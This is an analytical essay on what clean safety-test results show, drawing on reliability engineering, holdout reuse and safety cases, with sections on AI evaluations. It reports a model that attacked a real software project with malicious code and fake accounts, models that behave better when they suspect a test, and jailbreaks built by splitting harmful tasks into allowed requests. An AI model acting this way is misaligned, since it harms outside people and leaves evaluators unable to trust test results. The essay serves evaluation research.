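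If a model suspects that it is being tested, a clean result may be almost no evidence of safety, depending on how the model responds. Suppose an unsafe model would cause harm in 10% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 95% of tests. It then causes harm in only 0.5% of tests, so it has a 61% chance of passing 100 of them. If the tester initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was unsafe, and a safe model always passes, the clean result lowers that chance only to 13%. If the unsafe model never suspected a test, it would pass all 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts, and the same clean result would be very strong evidence of safety.

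A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that developers should report how much this awareness changes behaviour, as well as how often models notice tests. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

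A cautious estimate counts only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being evaluated. If it passed 3,000 tests but suspected an evaluation in 2,850 of them, the other 150 would give an upper limit of 2% on its failure rate, instead of 0.1%. Even this may be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the tests that arouse no suspicion may be the ones that give it the least incentive to cause harm.

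Testing the search on a model with a planted fault doesn't solve the problem either. Kaur notes that the search may look better than it is if the model under investigation behaves differently when tested and the model with the planted fault doesn't.

### A model that attacked a target it knew was real

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not explain every difference between models. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real.

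In October the institute published an investigation of this explanation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The rate of attack didn't fall. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

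After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered direct questions by saying, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A tester who only asked questions would have seen mostly reassuring answers from a model that went on to attack every time. Clean results from short questions may not carry over to long tasks, even when both concern the same action.

The replay also shows that testers shouldn't dismiss a violation just because the model called its surroundings simulated. But it doesn't make clean results from other models more trustworthy. Mythos 5 failed regardless of what it learned about the target, whereas another model might pass only because it recognises the test. A model that is told a target is real may also still believe that it is being tested.

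In 100 new simulated scenarios from the same investigation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Three later Anthropic models did so far less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models considered that they might be in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models are safer or better at recognising such tests.

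A model that believes its surroundings are fake can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might behave better when it believes its actions have real effects.

### Testing again after a repair

If the company finds a violation, it will probably repair the controller and test it again. Daniels and Tudor point out that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures that engineers have since repaired. Neither system has a known fault at the end, but the second is likely to have more unknown ones.

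*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how much testing to require after a repair. Its example is a reactor protection system whose failure rate had to be below one in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the system fails on one of them, the regulator insists on a repair, and the obvious next step is to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,603.

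Restarting the test after each repair is less strict than it seems, because it discards the evidence of the failure along with the successful demands before it. Software with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each attempt. If the repairs never improved it, it would have about a 50% chance of passing within 69 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright propose two stricter rules. Both treat the failure as if it could have happened just as easily in the repaired version. The first requires 99% confidence, given all demands and failures so far, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The second requires a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will produce no failures. Littlewood and Wright chose 46 so that both rules would require the same number of demands if nothing failed.

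| Failures so far | Total demands for a failure rate below one in 1,000 | Total demands for the next 46 to be clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

*Bayesian calculations with a uniform prior. An ordinary confidence bound needs exactly one more demand in each row of the middle column.*

Under the first rule, if the system fails on the 1,000th demand, it must pass 5,635 more after repair. But if it fails on the 4,600th, it must pass only 2,035 more, fewer than in the original test. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule, under which a failure always makes the next test longer. Under that rule, a system that fails on the 4,600th demand must pass 4,629 more after repair.

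One failure in n demands doubles the estimated failure rate, from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2). The system then needs about 2n demands in total, with no further failures, to bring the estimate back to 1/(n + 2).

Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the system worse, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. This is a serious omission for learned systems, because retraining can change every weight in the network. The second rule gives some protection, since the new version always has to pass more than 4,602 demands of its own. Under the first rule, most of the evidence could come from a controller that no longer exists. If the company retrains many times, it also has to divide the permitted error among the rounds, as with any other repeated check.

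### What an update does to the evidence

Updates raise the same problem even if nothing has failed. Daniels and Tudor write that a reliability claim applies only to the version that engineers tested, running on the same hardware.

The company can carry over some evidence to a new version if it knows how much the two versions differ. Every failure of the new version is either an input on which the old one also failed or an input on which the two verdicts differ, so

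new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs with different verdicts

If the old limit was 0.1% and the verdicts differ on at most 0.05% of drives, the new limit is 0.15%. This doesn't help the company much, because it has to run the new version to make the comparison, and it could easily check those drives against the distance rule directly. The comparison is more useful if judging an output takes much more work than recognising that two outputs are identical.

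### Using the same tests twice

Rerunning old tests is a good way to check that a repair worked, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the controller fails on one drive in 200. The company runs 3,000 random drives, sees 15 violations, and adds those 15 drives to the training data. In the worst case, the controller learns to handle those 15 drives but improves on no others. All 3,000 drives now pass, and the rule of three appears to give an upper limit of 0.1%, but the true failure rate is still about 0.5%. The controller would have less than a one in three million chance of passing 3,000 new random drives without a violation.

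A developer can adapt a system to a test set without training on it. If she tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best, her choice depends on chance features of that set. Machine-learning researchers usually keep a holdout, data they don't use for training, but each result they see from it can influence what they try next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how to use a holdout many times without losing its value. Their method, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout. Each time the developer asks how well a version performs, it follows these steps:

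1. It calculates the result on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the training result.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer learns very little about individual cases in the holdout and can't adapt a system to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate even if the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them count against the budget.

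"The reusable holdout" demonstrates the problem with artificial data in which the correct labels were random, so no method could predict them more than 50% of the time. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 variables using both the training data and an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases. The resulting predictor appeared to be about 63% accurate on that holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

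The method suits estimates of average performance better than limits on rare failures. Its guarantee allows an error of some fixed size, and halving that error takes about four times as many holdout cases. To keep the error below 0.1 percentage points, the company would need more than a million holdout drives. The company also couldn't look at the drives that failed, which engineers usually need to do before they can repair anything. To set a single limit of one in 1,000 on the final version's failure rate, it would need only 2,995 new random drives.

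## How to report a clean result in a safety argument

A regulator deciding whether the company may sell its controller needs to know what the 3,000 clean drives show about its safety on the road. In industries such as nuclear power, companies answer such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bishop and colleagues note that some safety standards require one.

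### Where a clean result enters a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this controller is safe enough to sell for motorway use". The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The safety case also includes doubts that could defeat the argument, often called defeaters, and the responses to them.

The random version of the company's tests supports one small, low-level claim in the argument, that with 95% confidence the company's checking program would flag fewer than one in 1,000 drives from the test distribution. The claim about motorway use also depends on several linking claims, and more clean drives wouldn't support any of them.

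| Linking claim | A doubt that could defeat it | Evidence that could answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A car that obeys the distance rule is safe | The rule ignores cars approaching from behind | Crash records |
| The checking program catches violations | It may miss very short ones | Drives known to break the rule |
| The simulator reproduces the controller's behaviour on the road | Simulated sensor readings may be too clean | The same drives on a test track |
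| Customers' drives resemble the test distribution | Some customers tow trailers | Records of customers' drives |
| Customers get the version that the company tested | An update may have changed the weights | A comparison of the two files |

Putting numbers on these doubts shows which matter most. If the program may miss one violation in five, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the total variation distance between simulated and customer drives may also be as high as 1%, the limit for customers is 1.125%. Running 30,000 clean drives instead of 3,000 would lower that only to about 1.01%, so the company should spend its money studying how customers drive.

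The adaptive test can help address a different doubt, that some rare combination of events always makes the controller fail. Random drives would probably miss such a combination. A safety case can use both kinds of test as long as it keeps their drive counts separate.

Researchers including Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) and Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) have proposed safety cases for advanced AI too. According to Kaur, these researchers ask whether several kinds of evidence together justify deploying a system. Kaur measures the weight of a single piece of evidence, a clean result, in bits.

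### What a report needs to contain

Readers can judge a clean result only if they know how the testers got it. Kaur proposes a 22-entry template that a developer would fill in for every model and every category of harm. The table compares this template with the information used in earlier sections to interpret the company's tests.

| What to report | Details | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The exact rule and what counts as a violation | Asks for the category of harm and the threat |
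| Judging | Who or what checked each run, and how often violations slip through | No separate entry |
| System | Version, settings and active safeguards | Names the model but has no entry for safeguards |
| Method | The test distribution, or the search tool and its settings | Included |
| Trials | What counts as one trial, and how many were independent | Included, with entries for similar trials |
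| Stopping rule | When testing would end, and when the testers decided this | No entry |
| Failures | Every violation, including those in earlier versions, and any repairs | Asks only for the number of violations |
| Strength | A confidence bound or a detection probability | Included, with the rate of harm from an acceptable system |
| Claim | What the testers conclude | Included |

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Kaur separately recommends that developers publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before testing, which would cover the stopping rule. Measuring detection probability on a system with a known fault also accounts for violations that the judge misses, provided both tests use the same judge. The missing entry for repairs is more serious, because a developer could find 15 violations, train the system on those cases, rerun them and truthfully enter zero violations.

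The template also has entries that the table leaves out. One covers how consistently a model behaves when testers reword a request, and another covers how well it resists kinds of attack that its developer held back. The last entry covers whether the harm may be too rare for any practical number of tests to detect. If so, Kaur wants the developer to admit that clean results can't settle the matter and to name the other evidence it relies on.

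The template's formula for effective sample size can give the wrong answer because it uses the number of answers sampled per prompt instead of the number of similar trials in a group. Suppose an evaluator tests 520 unrelated prompts, samples five answers to each, and counts a prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful. The prompts are independent, so the effective sample size is 520, but with a correlation of 0.1 the formula gives 371. If the 520 prompts instead came in families of ten paraphrases, with one answer each, the formula would give 520, although the effective sample size would be about 274 at the same correlation.

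### One sentence rewritten twice

Suppose the company writes only that "no violations were found in 3,000 tests" in its draft report. A full report of the random version, with invented details, might read as follows.

> The company tested version 4.2 of its cruise controller in simulation, with the car's separate emergency brake switched off. The specification required that, at every instant of a drive, the gap to the car ahead be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed in metres per second. A program checked every simulated step. It had flagged all 300 drives in a separate set known to violate the specification, so at 95% confidence it misses fewer than 1% of such violations. The company decided in advance to run 3,000 drives, drew each one independently from the distribution in its test plan, and used none of them in training. No earlier version had taken this test. Every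 drive ran to the end, and the program flagged no violations. At 95% confidence, the program would flag fewer than one in 1,000 drives from this distribution. Allowing for violations that it misses, fewer than one in 990 would violate the specification, at 90% confidence. This limit applies to customers only if their drives resemble the test distribution, which the company argues separately.

The confidence falls to 90% because the final limit depends on two results, each with a 5% chance of error. A report of the adaptive version would need a different claim.

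> The company searched in simulation for violations by version 4.2 of its cruise controller, with the car's separate emergency brake switched off. The specification required the gap to the car ahead to be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed in metres per second at every instant of a drive. A program checked every simulated step, and had flagged all 300 drives in a separate set known to break the rule. A simulated-annealing tool started from one random drive and used the margins over the required gap in earlier drives to choose each new one. The company had decided in advance to stop at the first violation or after 3,000 drives, and the tool completed all 3,000 without finding one. The smallest margin was 0.8 metres. These drives form one campaign and count as one trial. To estimate the chance that a campaign would detect a fault, the company planted a different fault in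 each of 50 copies of the controller and ran a fresh campaign on every copy, with the same settings. Forty campaigns found a violation, an estimated detection rate of 80% (95% interval 66% to 90%). A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of a fault of these kinds should now put it between 2.4% and 7.8%. The search gives no useful limit on how often the controller fails, in simulation or on the road, and the 80% estimate may not hold for faults that are harder to find than the planted ones.

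Without the 50 extra campaigns, the company would have to write that it doesn't know how often its search finds faults, and it couldn't give any numbers in the last paragraph. The report should include the lowest score because a car that came within 0.8 metres of breaking the rule might break it under a better search.

### What AI laboratories report

Kaur's preliminary review covers nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result gives exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. This is presumably the Claude 2 result, with four harmful results from 328 prompts. None of the nine documents gives the information about similar trials that a reader needs to interpret such a result.

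Some newer reports are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model faced extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none of its runs. OpenAI writes that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers only two planted targets in unusual conditions. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after publishing the card.

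The text about this test doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't use the zero attacks observed to calculate an upper limit on the attack rate. No attacks in 100 independent runs would put that rate below about 3%, and none in 10,000 would put it below 0.03%.

Another part of OpenAI's report does give the counts. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra carry out the next step of each in simulation, and used an automatic monitor to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 ratings of 3 and none of 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the rate of level-4 ratings would be about one in 18,000. The actual rate of level-4 actions could be higher if the monitor misses some. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users.

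Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about its own results in the same report. Astra never falsified a data label in 20,000 runs of a simulated research task whose prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. If the runs were independent trials, the upper limit on the falsification rate would be 0.015%. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, and Apollo had only three days for its evaluation. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

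Reports of adaptive searches usually describe how much work the testers did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, and states which one each evaluation used. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software exploits. They got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

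If those requests had been random draws, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.05% on the failure rate. But testers adapt their requests to earlier answers, so there were far fewer independent trials than requests. To judge how reassuring the result is, readers would need to know how often the same testers succeed against a model with a known weakness. Anthropic could measure this by giving the testers a version with one safeguard secretly disabled.

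Anthropic's account of how it judged violations is more useful. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In one, Fable 5.1 had identified and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a harmful task into requests that the policy also allows. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and four produced one with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic argues the second model supplied the critical steps. Because Anthropic published these details, a reader who thinks Fable 5.1 shouldn't have contributed at all can count four violations.

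Anthropic also writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards such as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks. A jailbreak that worked on only one task might not count. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak of the previous model. A hacker claimed to have broken that model's safeguards shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

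For Astra, OpenAI reports that four outside organisations found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. It also estimates that one part of its automated search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip, counting only the model under test. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the outside testers worked before or after those steps. If they worked before, the jailbreaks they missed would be evidence of how likely they were to find one that existed.

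### What standards and frameworks ask for

Guidance for learned systems tends to describe good evidence without saying how much is enough. *Verification of the learned model*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence that a model will meet its safety requirements in all defined operating scenarios. The test data must cover those scenarios sufficiently and be separate from the training data, and developers must state and check their assumptions about the environment. The guidance doesn't specify a number of tests or a level of confidence, so two companies could follow it and produce evidence of very different strength.

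The IEC 61508 standard does give numbers, in an optional annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. These are the figures for systems that rarely have to act:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
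| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

These numbers are stricter than the levels require. By the rule of three, 300 clean demands are enough to show that a system fails less than once in 100 demands, which would put it within level 2. The annex sets the number at 3,000, which is enough to reach the safest end of that level's range.

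If each drive counted as one demand, the company's 3,000 drives would meet level 2 at 95% confidence. But a cruise controller works continuously, and for such systems the annex counts hours. Level 1 requires three million hours without a failure at 95% confidence. If each drive lasted half an hour, the company would have 1,500 hours, a two-thousandth of what it needs for even the lowest level. The choice of unit matters far more here than the choice between 95% and 99% confidence. (The table that Daniels and Tudor print gives only 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a misprint for 4.6 million, since higher confidence can't take fewer hours.)

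AI companies' frameworks leave more to judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that identify risks systematically, analyse what a model can do and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, describes the framework as improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

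Anthropic has a compliance framework for rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and provides for outside evaluators to test models with and without safety training. Anthropic's summary of the framework mentions no minimum number of tests or level of confidence. A company can therefore describe its process in detail without giving readers the information they need to calculate what a clean result shows.

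### Whether a safety case should state confidence as a number

Bishop and colleagues argue that people who write safety cases should state their confidence in each claim as a probability, including claims that rest partly on expert judgement. Daniels and Tudor think failure rates for software already give a false impression of precision, and would presumably object even more to a probability based on opinion.

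The Sizewell B reactor shows the problem with not putting a number on confidence. The regulator settled for a limit of one in 1,000 on the protection software's failure rate after a review found that this would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues report that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were in the new limit, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how anyone had accounted for the chance that the software was worse. Later tests under representative conditions supported the limit with high confidence, but the regulator had already licensed the reactor.

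Leaving out that remaining chance can cause a large error. Let y be the claimed limit on the failure rate, and x the assessor's doubt that the limit holds. In the worst case, the system fails at rate y if the claim is true and every time if it is false, so

chance of failure on the next demand ≤ x + y − xy

Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The chance of failure on a given demand could still be as high as 1.001%, because there is a 1% chance that the engineer is wrong, and in the worst case the system would then always fail. This is ten times the failure rate the engineer would report by claiming one in 1,000 and treating that as certain. Clean tests reduce this worst case quickly, because a system that always fails doesn't pass any. Readers can't calculate the worst case if they know only that the engineer has "high confidence".

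A calculation can also show when more testing is a waste of money. Suppose the company treats its 95% confidence from testing as a degree of belief and has a separate 5% doubt about the simulator. Its total doubt is then at most 10%. Raising the test confidence to 99.9% would take 6,905 clean drives and lower that limit only to 5.1%.

Daniels and Tudor reply that the assumptions behind such numbers are often false without anyone noticing. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, the usual formula would put the failure rate below about one in 22,000, at 95% confidence, but the next run is certain to fail. They also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each doesn't show that one copy will run for two hours.

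These runs were not independent, so the formula never applied, as a defender of numbers could point out. But that doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know the counter exists. Her safety case would contain a precise figure and no warning. For a learned system, the most important doubts are often of this kind. The simulator may leave out a situation, or the model may recognise tests without mentioning it. Any probability she gave for these would be mostly a guess.

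Daniels and Tudor also cite the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting reliability because the results did not deserve confidence. The passage they quote is about predictions from a program's structure or from how quickly developers find defects, so it isn't an argument against random tests of a finished version.

British nuclear regulators have tried to build confidence without measuring it. A study group set up after Sizewell B discussed a rule that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but according to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted the rule by 2011. The regulators' revised principles require that a team independent of the suppliers check the finished software and that the test programme be independently assessed. Such a team might well find the counter, which no calculation from the test results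 would reveal.

Kaur raises the possibility of rejecting any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds what all its evidence could support, but doubts this would work for real cases, which mix calculations with verbal arguments. For the same reason, giving a single overall probability for a learned system seems premature.

The company can still calculate how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the regulator's decision, without guessing how likely the assumption is to be false. Suppose the regulator will accept a violation on at most one customer drive in 200, or 0.5%. The limit from the tests is 0.125%, allowing for a checking program that misses one violation in five. That leaves 0.375 percentage points for any difference between simulated and customer drives. If the simulator has no trailers and customers tow them on more than about one drive in 270, the argument fails.
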